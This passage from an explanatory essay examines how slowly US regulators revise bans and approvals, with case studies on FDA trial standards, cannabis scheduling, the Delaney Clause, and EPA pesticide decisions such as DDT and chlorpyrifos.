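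The revision lag was therefore about 34 years, of which the FDA accounted for less than two. Banning thalidomide by name would have been popular in 1962, but if Congress had done so, lifting the ban for a small number of leprosy patients would have required another act of Congress.

### Loosening without a new statute

People harmed by slow drug approval usually don't know it, but AIDS patients in the 1980s did. They were dying while promising drugs were still in trials, and in October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access.

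In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval by regulation. The 1962 amendments had required substantial evidence of effectiveness but left the agency to decide which effects counted. Under accelerated approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a company can win approval with a surrogate endpoint, a measure that predicts a benefit to patients, and must then run a confirmatory trial. For an HIV drug, the surrogate might be the number of certain immune cells in the blood, which changes long before a trial can show whether the drug saves lives.

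The latest loosening involved even less procedure. On 18 February 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's center for biological products, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial, with confirmatory evidence. The agency's usual standard had been two trials since the 1960s, according to BioPharma Dive, although many recent drugs had won approval with one. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law had not required two trials since 1997, when Congress amended it to allow a single trial with confirmatory evidence.

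Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials and 300 of them work. Each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works and, at the conventional statistical threshold, a 2.5 percent chance of passing one that doesn't.

| | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials required | 243 | Fewer than 1 |
| One trial required | 270 | 17 or 18 |

Requiring one trial instead of two gains 27 effective drugs and lets in about 17 useless ones. It also saves the time and money of a second trial. The confirmatory evidence should catch some of the 17, and how many it catches depends largely on how demanding the FDA is about that evidence.

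Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The public could not comment on it beforehand, as it could have on a proposed rule. Because the policy was announced in a journal article, a later commissioner could also go back to two trials just as quickly.

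### Withdrawing an approval

In February 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The approval relied on one trial of 463 women, in which 37 percent of those given the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those given a placebo. The FDA accepted later delivery as a surrogate for infant health, but the company still had to show that the babies were healthier.

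The confirmatory trial, with 1,708 women, reported its results in March 2019. Eleven percent of the women on Makena delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on the placebo, and their babies were no healthier. That October an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The manufacturer argued that the women in this trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, so the drug had less chance to help them. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023.

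Makena was on the market for twelve years, the last four of them after it failed the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The FDA could legally withdraw it throughout that time, but first had to give the manufacturer notice and a hearing. In December 2022 Congress simplified the withdrawal procedure and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. These changes should shorten future delays, although a company with a profitable product will still have strong reason to contest the evidence.

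### The drug-lag debate

By the early 1970s some researchers believed that the 1962 amendments were doing more harm than good. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that British doctors often had new drugs years earlier, a gap that became known as the drug lag.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict that, without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1963 to 1970. They introduced about 16 a year. Peltzman also found little sign that the amendments had kept ineffective drugs off the market, because new drugs held their market share no better after 1962 than before. He concluded that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

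Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, three years before the amendments. FDA officials added that most of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins replied to Peltzman in 1975 that sales are a poor test of effectiveness, since doctors and patients often can't tell whether a drug is working. The review of older drugs supports this point, because hundreds of the products the FDA found ineffective had been selling for years.

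The best check on the lost innovation is a 1978 comparison of the United States and Britain by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas. Britain had not passed a similar law in 1962. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something other than the amendments was making drugs harder to find in both countries. If Britain shows what would have happened without the amendments, they roughly halved American research productivity. Peltzman was probably right that the law substantially reduced innovation, but he attributed too much of the decline to it and gave it too little credit for removing useless drugs.

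None of these studies could measure the disasters that were avoided. Practolol, a heart drug that Wardell thought American patients were missing, damaged some British patients' eyes and came off the general market in Britain in the mid-1970s.

### User fees and review deadlines

In 1992, Congress responded to slow reviews by letting the FDA charge companies a fee for each application. In return, the agency promised to review most applications by a deadline, which is now ten months for standard drugs and six for urgent ones. For novel drugs, that period begins after an initial 60-day check. Average review times fell from more than two years to about one.

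The FDA's power to charge drug companies review fees expires every five years, and the current law runs out in September 2027. Fees pay for well over half of the agency's drug review program, so without a renewal it would have to lay off many of its reviewers. Drug companies also want renewal, because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed it. Congress has renewed the fees every time and has often changed drug law in the same bill. The 1997 renewal let the FDA approve a drug on the basis of one trial, and the 2007 renewal, which followed the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx, let it order new safety studies of drugs already on sale.

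Unlike the assault weapons ban, the ban on selling unapproved drugs can't lapse for lack of renewal, because only the funding expires. The drawback is that the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry it regulates, which gives companies a regular opportunity to ask for faster reviews.

Deadlines may also affect safety. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, these drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind. The FDA replied that the study contained errors about individual drugs and that the differences were not statistically significant when the FDA's own data were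 used. Carpenter and his colleagues reanalyzed the data and stood by their main finding.

Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so reclassifying a handful can change the result, and the 5.5 figure deserves little weight. The broader concern is more plausible, because a deadline makes a reviewer with an unresolved doubt decide sooner.

### Cannabis in Schedule I

Congress restricted cannabis before it knew how dangerous the drug was. In an August 1970 letter reproduced by the reference site ProCon, Roger Egeberg, a senior federal health official, mentioned "a considerable void in our knowledge" and advised keeping cannabis in Schedule I "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway." In a speech published by the Department of Justice (1970), Attorney General John Mitchell described a plan for a committee that would recommend within 24 months how strictly to control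 the drug.

The resulting commission, chaired by Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania, reported in March 1972. It recommended that possessing cannabis for private use no longer be a crime. President Nixon rejected the advice and Congress did not act on it. The act attached no legal consequence to the commission's findings, so cannabis stayed in Schedule I. Congress had intended something like a moratorium, but had written neither an end date nor a condition for lifting it into the law.

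But Congress had given officials a way to revise the schedules. The D.C. Circuit's *National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1977) explains that it expected research to cast doubt on some of its initial choices. The Attorney General, who has delegated the power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), can move a drug to another schedule after a scientific evaluation by the health department and an opportunity for a hearing. Anyone may petition for a change.

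The advocacy group NORML petitioned in May 1972 to have cannabis moved out of Schedule I. In September the DEA's predecessor refused to accept the petition, saying that a 1961 United Nations drug treaty ruled out the change. The court ordered the government to consider it. In 1975 the DEA's acting head denied the petition because a health official had written that cannabis had no accepted medical use. He wrote that cannabis therefore had to stay in Schedule I, "no matter the weight of the scientific or medical evidence" the petitioners might produce. The court sent the case back again in 1977.

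In 1988, after long hearings, DEA administrative law judge Francis Young recommended moving cannabis to Schedule II. ProCon quotes him as finding it "unreasonable, arbitrary and capricious" to keep the drug from very ill people. The DEA's administrator overruled him. In 1991, in *ACT v. DEA*, the appeals court asked the agency to explain criteria that an illegal drug seemed unable to meet, such as being generally available. The agency revised its test and again refused to move cannabis. The court upheld that refusal in 1994, 22 years after the original rescheduling petition.

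The DEA also denied later petitions. According to DPA and MAPS, two groups that campaign for looser drug laws, the agency took 16 years to reach a final decision on the first petition, five on the second and nine on the third. It denied two more in 2016.

### Why the evidence didn't arrive

A drug needs an accepted medical use to leave Schedule I. The D.C. Circuit (2013) upheld the DEA's view that this required "adequate and well-controlled studies proving efficacy," and that no such studies of cannabis existed. The 1962 amendments use almost the same wording, but they apply to drug companies, which run trials because they will own the product. Nobody could patent the cannabis plant, so no company had much reason to pay for trials of it. Researchers who wanted to run trials needed special registration, and for about fifty years they could lawfully get cannabis from only one source, a farm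 at the University of Mississippi. The ban therefore held back evidence that might have ended it, much as in the worked example of a ban that stops research.

Cannabis-derived medicines did much better when a company sponsored them. In June 2018 the FDA approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy drug made from cannabidiol, a compound in the plant that doesn't cause a high. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) records that the agency moved such products to Schedule V, the least strict, that September. This took three months from FDA approval, while a petition about the plant itself took DEA 16 years.

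Tightening is also fast. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), the Attorney General can temporarily schedule a drug through an expedited procedure, with more limited fact-finding, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. In 1985 the DEA used this power to put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I within weeks of announcing its decision. The Controlled Substances Act thus already allows quick tightening and slow loosening, the asymmetry that the argument for rigidity supports. Cannabis shows how damaging this asymmetry can be when the harm is not irreversible and the strict rule also obstructs research.

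While the federal schedule for cannabis stayed the same, states and Congress worked around it. California allowed medical cannabis in 1996, and about 40 states now do. Every year since fiscal 2015, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. This gave patients and sellers some protection from prosecution, but their conduct remained a federal crime, and the protection depended on each year's budget.

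### Rescheduling from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 President Biden asked for a new review of how cannabis was scheduled. The health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, reversing its 2016 position. Evidence had accumulated since then, but the department had also changed its test. It now asked whether health professionals widely used cannabis under state law and whether credible science supported at least one of those uses. The Justice Department's lawyers accepted this approach, and DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2024) set out the proposed move in May 2024.

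The formal procedure then stalled. Hearings planned for January 2025 never took place, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). On 23 April 2026, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche bypassed the formal procedure and moved FDA-approved products containing cannabis, and cannabis covered by a state medical license, to Schedule III. His order took effect five days later.

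Blanche relied on a clause that lets the Attorney General choose whichever schedule best meets the country's treaty obligations, without the usual findings or hearings. Officials had invoked the same clause in 1972 to refuse NORML's petition. The 1977 ruling limited the clause, holding that the health department must still be consulted wherever the treaty leaves a choice of schedules. According to the DEA, Blanche responded that the department had already given its view in 2023. Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) reports that opponents are challenging the order in the D.C. Circuit.

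The revision lag depends on which evidence counts as decisive. Partial loosening came 38 years after Young's recommendation but less than three years after the health department's. Someone who thinks only large controlled trials can settle the question might say the decisive evidence still hasn't arrived.

All other cannabis, including the recreational cannabis that 24 states allow adults to use, remains in Schedule I. A hearing on moving it to Schedule III opened on 29 June 2026, and the DEA admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants. In September the judge paused the case to consider a GAO report on gaps in the government's written scheduling procedures. Hasse notes that the report made no finding about cannabis and that the DEA's decision had matched the health department's view in all 84 completed cases (*DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing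 Paperwork*, 2026).

In October, the judge refused to reopen the hearing. Angell (2026) reports in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that both sides had filed their final arguments by 6 November and that the judge had not yet made a recommendation. Once the judge does, the DEA must make the final decision, which the losing side can challenge in court. Cannabis companies are also suing over the rescheduling rules, and if a court strikes down the April order, state-licensed medical cannabis will return to Schedule I.

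## The Delaney Clause and the ban on cancer-causing food additives

The Delaney Clause, part of the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, forbids the FDA to approve any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The FDA has no power to loosen this ban, whereas the DEA could always move cannabis to a looser schedule. Congress later passed nearly identical clauses for color additives and for drugs given to farm animals, and all three are still law.

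### A ban inside a permit regime

The 1958 amendment required companies to get approval before adding a new substance to food. For most hazards, the FDA asks whether an additive is safe in the amounts people will eat, so it can approve a substance that is poisonous in large doses and limit its use. For cancer, the clause lets FDA scientists decide only whether an appropriate test shows that the substance causes the disease. They may reject a badly run study, but if they find that the substance causes cancer, the FDA must refuse or withdraw approval.

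Suppose a preservative prevents food poisoning but causes tumors in rats when it makes up 5 percent of their diet. Even if people would eat only a ten-thousandth of that dose, the FDA would have to ban it, because the clause makes the dose and the benefit irrelevant.

The clause is named after Representative James Delaney of New York. The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) traces it mainly to his anger at an FDA decision to allow food to contain small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. Delaney said the decision had opened a door that should be "slammed shut and locked."

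Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, also made a scientific argument for the clause, telling Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) quotes his promise to ask Congress for the power to set limits once science provided a basis for them. But the law set no date or condition for reconsidering the ban. As with cannabis, Congress responded to a gap in knowledge with a restriction that would continue even if the gap were filled.

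### How the rule became stricter

A standard cancer test gives high doses to about 50 animals of each sex. Suppose a substance would cause tumors in one rat in 10,000 at the dose people eat. Fifty rats on that dose would almost certainly develop none. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, a dose 2,000 times as large would cause tumors in one rat in five, or about ten of the 50, which researchers would notice. High doses make up for the small number of animals, but they also reveal carcinogens too weak to matter at ordinary doses.

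As laboratories ran more of these tests, the clause applied to more substances. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, and that by 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The industry's examples of the latter included vitamins C and D.

Chemists also got better at detecting traces. In the 1950s they could typically detect a residue of about one part per million, and by the 1980s they could often detect one part per billion or less. This mattered most for livestock drugs, because in 1962 Congress had exempted cancer-causing drugs from the ban if they left no residue in meat that an approved test could detect. Suppose meat contains two parts per billion of a drug and the approved test can only detect ten or more. The drug is legal, but it becomes illegal if regulators adopt a test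 that can detect one part per billion, even though the risk to people who eat the meat is the same.

The FDA tried to get around this by treating a residue as no residue if it was too small to pose a significant risk. A 1995 Justice Department opinion, reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, concluded that the agency could not do so once an approved test had detected the drug.

### Saccharin and the moratorium on a ban

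In 1977 saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had banned its main rival, cyclamate, in 1969. That March the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin too, after a Canadian study found bladder tumors in male rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin. The agency estimated that a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose.

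The FDA did not think the risk was trivial, however. It estimated that one diet drink a day could cause up to four extra bladder cancers per 10,000 people over a lifetime. If every American drank that much, there could be as many as 1,200 extra cases a year.

Many diabetics and dieters protested to Congress, as did the diet drink industry. In November 1977 Congress passed a law that placed an 18-month moratorium on any FDA ban of saccharin, required a warning label and commissioned further study. The moratorium expired in May 1979 and Congress did not renew it until June 1980, but the FDA left saccharin on the market in the meantime. Congress extended the moratorium seven times, the last time until 2002, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991.

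During the 1990s researchers worked out why the rats had developed tumors. In rat urine, large doses of sodium saccharin form crystals that irritate the bladder until its lining grows abnormally. This does not happen in people, whose urine has a different composition. The World Health Organization's cancer agency accepted this explanation in 1998. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in May 2000, and Congress repealed the warning label that December.

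Revising the label requirement took about two years from the agency's conclusion. Had the 1977 ban gone ahead, saccharin would have been off the market for more than twenty years before that evidence was complete. Congress turned out to be right to keep it on sale, but it did so because millions of voters used the product, not because it had good evidence in 1977 that the rat tumors were irrelevant.

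Cyclamate had fewer defenders after the FDA banned it. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1985 that the evidence did not show that cyclamate itself caused cancer. More than forty years later, the FDA still does not allow it in food.

### Two dyes and a one-in-19-billion risk

Congress had kept one sweetener on the market without changing the clause, so the FDA looked for flexibility elsewhere. Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 through 1979, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how the agency came to trust quantitative risk assessment, which combines animal test results with estimates of human exposure. In one early success, the FDA approved a green dye that contained a trace of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1984.

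The FDA went further in August 1986, when it approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics that people swallow little or none of. It acknowledged that both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. But a panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. The FDA argued that the law does not apply to trivial matters, a doctrine known as de minimis, and proposed to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial.

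If all 240 million Americans at the time had faced these risks for a lifetime, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers. The orange dye would have had about a one in 80 chance of causing even one. The FDA's 1977 estimate of the risk from saccharin was about 3,600 times the risk from the red dye.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial, comparing the one-in-a-million threshold to eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days. It still ruled against the FDA in October 1987, "with some reluctance." Congress had told the agency to weigh exposure and other factors for every hazard except cancer, which suggested that Congress meant the cancer rule to be absolute. The judges noted that an absolute rule could make people less safe. A company that can't use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch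 to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the general safety standard allows.

The court said the FDA should ask Congress for relief. Congress has never amended the color clause, so the revision lag for these dyes is 41 years, counting from the panel's report in 1985. The small loss to the public helps to explain the delay, since few people will write to Congress about a discontinued shade of lipstick.

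### Pesticides and the 1996 bargain

Until 1996 the clause also applied to some pesticide residues. The EPA could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops after weighing its benefits, and processed food could contain residue up to the limit set for the raw crop. If processing raised the concentration above that limit, the residue legally became a food additive, and the clause banned it.

Suppose grapes contain the legal limit of 10 milligrams of pesticide per kilogram, and four kilograms of grapes dry to one kilogram of raisins. If no pesticide is lost, the raisins contain 40 milligrams per kilogram and are illegal. Yet someone who eats the kilogram of raisins gets the same 40 milligrams as someone who eats the four kilograms of grapes. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences called this the Delaney paradox and recommended one negligible-risk standard for raw and processed food.

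In October 1988 the EPA listed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin among the pesticides that caused cancer, but it left in place their approvals for processed foods, including raisins, flour, cottonseed oil and mint oil. The EPA judged the risks negligible, which, according to GAO, generally meant no more than one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. At that limit, 250 million people would have about 250 extra cancers.

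Opponents petitioned the EPA in May 1989, lost, and went to the Ninth Circuit. The court ruled in July 1992 that the size of the risk made no difference and that any change was up to Congress. Tightening the restriction therefore took three years and nine months from the EPA's finding to the ruling, and longer in practice, because the EPA still had to revoke the approvals.

The ruling concerned four chemicals, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported the next day that it could affect dozens of pesticides. The EPA also had a policy of canceling a pesticide's approval for a raw crop if food processed from that crop could not legally contain it. Grape growers could therefore lose a pesticide because some grapes are made into raisins. Industry petitioners called this policy illegal and unsound, and the EPA sought public comment on their petition. In a settlement approved in 1995, the EPA agreed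 to a timetable for applying the clause to many more pesticides.

Bills to replace the clause with a negligible-risk standard had been before Congress in 1991, but farmers and food companies could tolerate the existing law as long as the EPA declined to enforce the clause strictly. After the ruling they needed a new law, so environmental groups could demand something in return. A 1993 National Academy of Sciences report on pesticides in children's diets also gave those groups a popular cause. In the terms of the gridlock model, the court had made the law so strict in practice that both sides could gain from a compromise.

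The House passed the Food Quality Protection Act by 417 votes to 0 in July 1996, the Senate passed it without opposition, and President Clinton signed it on 3 August. The act removed pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. It required a reasonable certainty of no harm for both raw and processed food, which for cancer meant a risk of no more than about one in a million. Environmental groups gained a review of all existing residue limits within ten years and an extra tenfold safety margin for children, unless reliable data showed that a smaller margin was safe. The election that November also gave both parties a reason to agree.

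Congress loosened the Delaney Clause nine years after the Academy's 1987 report and four years after the ruling. It only removed pesticides from the clause's scope, though many newspapers reported that Congress had repealed the whole clause.

### The case for the clause

The clause's defenders trusted the agencies less than they trusted rat studies. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* complained that the negligible-risk policy gave broad discretion to a "highly politicized" EPA, which had already used it to keep the growth regulator Alar and the fungicide captan in use on fruits and vegetables. A risk estimate depends on assumptions about how much people eat and how a rat's response to a huge dose translates to a person's response to a tiny one. A company can hire experts to dispute each assumption for years. Under the clause, it can contest only whether the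 substance causes cancer. Lobbying the agency therefore achieves much less, which is a practical argument for committing to a rigid rule.

Small risks also add up. If 100 separate uses of chemicals each carried a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk for 250 million people, together they would cause about 25,000 cancers, although a regulator could call each risk negligible. Flemming argued in 1960 that people already encounter many carcinogens they cannot avoid, which is a reason not to add more on purpose.

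The clause has also let outsiders make a reluctant agency act. In 2018 the FDA withdrew approval for several synthetic flavors after a petition, although, according to FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, the agency considered them safe in the amounts people ate. The latest case came in November, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). The Environmental Defense Fund and other petitioners got the FDA to revoke its approval for using methylene chloride, which causes cancer in laboratory animals, as a solvent in inks for marking fruit and vegetables.

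These advantages matter where an agency is slow or too close to industry. They were weaker against Congress, as saccharin showed, and they depend on the clause applying. Substances that experts generally recognize as safe do not count as food additives, and companies have been able to make that judgment themselves without telling the FDA. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the agency has proposed requiring notice of all such substances unless an exemption applies. The clause may also discourage research, because a company that tests an additive already on sale risks losing it over a single positive result.

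### Red No. 3

Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye that companies use in candy, frosting and some medicines, had been legal in food since 1907. By the 1980s, long-term studies had found thyroid tumors in male rats that ate large amounts of it, and the FDA was postponing its decision on the dye's use in cosmetics. Public Citizen asked the D.C. Circuit to end the delay in the same 1987 litigation, but the judges let the FDA finish studying how the tumors arose.

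In February 1990 the FDA stopped allowing Red Dye No. 3 in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin. People could still eat it because the approval for food was permanent and lasted until the FDA repealed it, whereas the approval for cosmetics was provisional and ended unless the FDA extended it. According to Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*, the agency announced in 1992 that it intended to repeal the food approval. It then left that approval in place for more than thirty years.

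The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned in 2008 and again with allies in 2022. The FDA revoked the approval in January 2025. Unusually, the FDA used its order (Federal Register, 2025) to defend the dye's safety at length. The dye raises a thyroid-stimulating hormone in male rats, which are much more sensitive to such changes than people are. It did not cause cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs, and studies in people found no consistent effect on the hormone.

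The FDA estimated that the heaviest consumers took in 0.25 milligrams of the dye per kilogram of body weight a day, while the dose that had no relevant effect on male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. The agency described this as a 210-fold margin, although the two figures differ by a factor of about 143. It concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard but that the clause still required a ban. In its public announcement, the FDA (2025) added that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information."

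Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of oral medicines have until 18 January 2028. The revision lag for tightening was almost 35 years from the FDA's 1990 finding to the order, and will be almost 37 when the food ban takes effect. That is a poor record for a rule whose main appeal is that it leaves agencies no choice. The clause required the FDA to ban the dye but set no deadline.

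For anyone persuaded that the dye is harmless, the delay in lifting the ban is what matters, and it is still growing. Food safety authorities in Europe and in Australia and New Zealand have also concluded that the rat tumors are of limited relevance to people. But under the present law, no further study of people can bring Red No. 3 back, because tumors in male rats are enough to require the ban.

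## Pesticide approvals in the United States and the European Union

Red No. 3 stayed in food longer than in cosmetics because only its food approval was permanent. Pesticide law shows the same difference between permanent and expiring approvals on a larger scale. The United States and the EU both forbid the sale of a pesticide until an authority approves it. An American approval, called a registration, continues until the EPA cancels it. An EU approval expires after about 10 to 15 years unless the European Commission renews it, so by law a pesticide leaves the European market if nobody acts. In practice, the Commission has routinely extended approvals when reviews ran late, so the two systems differ less than their statutes do.

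### Registration and cancellation in the United States

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company to register a pesticide with the EPA and pay for tests of its effects on people and wildlife. Since 1972 the Act has required that a pesticide not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and the EPA weighs those effects against the benefits to farmers and others. A pesticide that leaves residues in food also needs a tolerance, a legal limit on the residue. The EPA sets tolerances under the stricter safety test that replaced the zero-risk rule in 1996.

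If a company refuses to give up a registration, the EPA has to go through a cancellation procedure:

1. The EPA drafts a notice of its intent to cancel and normally sends it to the Department of Agriculture and a panel of scientific advisers at least 60 days before issuing it.
2. It issues the notice, which takes effect after 30 days unless the company corrects the problem or someone affected asks for a hearing.
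3. An administrative law judge holds a hearing much like a trial, in which the company has to show that the product still meets the standard.
4. The EPA makes the final decision, which the losing side can challenge in a federal appeals court.

The product stays on sale during the procedure unless the EPA also suspends it as an imminent hazard, so the company benefits from delay even though it has the burden of proof. The EPA therefore prefers to negotiate, and companies often give up some uses of a pesticide to keep the others.

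### DDT

Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made the insecticide DDT a public controversy in 1962. In October 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups petitioned the Department of Agriculture, which then regulated pesticides, to cancel all uses of DDT. The department cancelled only some. In January 1971 the D.C. Circuit ordered the newly created EPA to begin cancellation proceedings for the rest.

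The hearings on DDT lasted from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 witnesses and more than 9,000 pages of testimony. In April the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping DDT's essential uses. He concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that those uses did not harm wildlife. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, disagreed, and on 14 June 1972 he cancelled nearly all remaining uses, mostly on cotton, effective at the end of the year. He gave more weight to evidence that DDT persists for years, builds up in food chains and thins the eggshells of some birds, and he thought farmers had adequate alternatives. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1973.

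DDT was cancelled two years and eight months after the petition and almost ten years after *Silent Spring*. By then, annual American use had fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million, partly because insects had become resistant, so manufacturers had less to lose than a decade earlier.

The law gave Ruckelshaus the final decision, though defenders of DDT still complain that he overruled Sweeney, the official who had heard the witnesses. Later evidence has undermined Sweeney's finding on wildlife. The same discretion let the EPA make exceptions, as it did in 1974 when it allowed the Forest Service to spray DDT against an outbreak of tussock moths in northwestern forests. If a statute had banned DDT, this exception would have required an act of Congress.

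### Chlorpyrifos

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that attacks the nervous system. High doses cause tremors and nausea in people, and several studies have linked exposure before birth to slower brain development. The Peanut Grower, a trade magazine, reports that two environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to revoke all tolerances for chlorpyrifos, which are the maximum residues allowed on food. Revoking a tolerance effectively bans the pesticide on that crop, and the EPA can do it by issuing a rule, without first holding a cancellation hearing.

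The EPA proposed to revoke the tolerances in 2015. In March 2017, under a new administration, it denied the petition and said the science was unresolved. The Ninth Circuit ruled in April 2021 that the agency could not keep the tolerances without finding them safe, and wrote that the EPA's delay had "exposed a generation of American children to unsafe levels of chlorpyrifos." The EPA revoked all the tolerances that August, almost 14 years after the petition.

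Farm groups sued, and in November 2023 the Eighth Circuit threw out the revocation. In 2020, EPA staff had identified 11 crops on which chlorpyrifos might still be safe if farmers stopped using it on others. The court held that the agency should have considered keeping the tolerances for those 11 crops. Its ruling restored the tolerances for every crop, including those the EPA had no plan to defend.

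In December 2024 the EPA proposed to revoke all tolerances except those for the 11 crops, which include apples, soybeans and wheat. Agriculture Dive reports that these crops accounted for about 55 percent of the chlorpyrifos used in farming from 2014 to 2018, and that the EPA expected total use to fall by 70 percent from historical levels. Manufacturers had already agreed to stop producing the chemical for other crops, so the proposal mostly confirmed existing practice. In February 2025, when the petition was more than 17 years old, the agency reopened the proposal for another 30 days of comments, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Gives 30 More Days to Yell About Banned Pesticide Comeback?* (2025). The old tolerances remain the law until the EPA issues a final rule.

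The EPA took so long partly because it was reluctant to act, but the case also shows how a permanent approval favors the product. For years, the EPA left the tolerances in place partly because the science was unresolved, although the law required it to be reasonably certain that they were safe.

### An emergency suspension

The EPA can act much faster if it finds an emergency. On 6 August 2024 it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on broccoli, cabbage and onions. Sales and use had to stop at once, before any hearing. The EPA had found that DCPA could disrupt thyroid hormones in a fetus and lead to low birth weight and lasting damage to brain development. Pregnant women who handled the product could be exposed to 4 to 20 times the level the agency considered safe.

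The EPA's emergency suspension of DCPA was its first in almost 40 years. The manufacturer, AMVAC, soon agreed to cancel its remaining registrations. The EPA later closed its review of DCPA because the last American registrations had ended, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Closes Pesticide Cases Involving Jojoba Oil and Calcium Lactate* (2025).

The EPA asked AMVAC for a thyroid study of DCPA in 2013, with a deadline in 2016, and received it in August 2022. The revision lag was two years if counted from the study's arrival to the suspension, but more than 11 years if counted from the request. AMVAC could keep selling DCPA while the study was overdue, whereas a company seeking a first registration can't sell the pesticide until it has supplied the data. The EU had already removed DCPA from its market in 2009.

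### The 15-year reviews

In 2007, Congress amended FIFRA to require the EPA to review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years. The EPA had to finish the first round, for products registered before October 2007, by 1 October 2022. Companies can keep selling a pesticide if its review is late, as the EPA (2022) confirmed just before the deadline.

At that deadline, the EPA had issued final decisions in 151 of 726 cases and interim decisions in 431, according to The National Law Review. An interim decision can require new safety measures while the agency completes other work, such as its assessment of endangered species. Congress then moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. The EPA (2023) blamed the delay on Covid-19, late data from companies, lawsuits and a lack of resources. Including newer products, it had 789 cases due by 2026 and had issued final decisions in 20 percent of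 them.

That left about 630 final decisions to make in three and a half years, or 180 a year. The agency had averaged ten a year over the first 15 years. Many cases needed only the endangered species work, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the task, but the new deadline was never very realistic.

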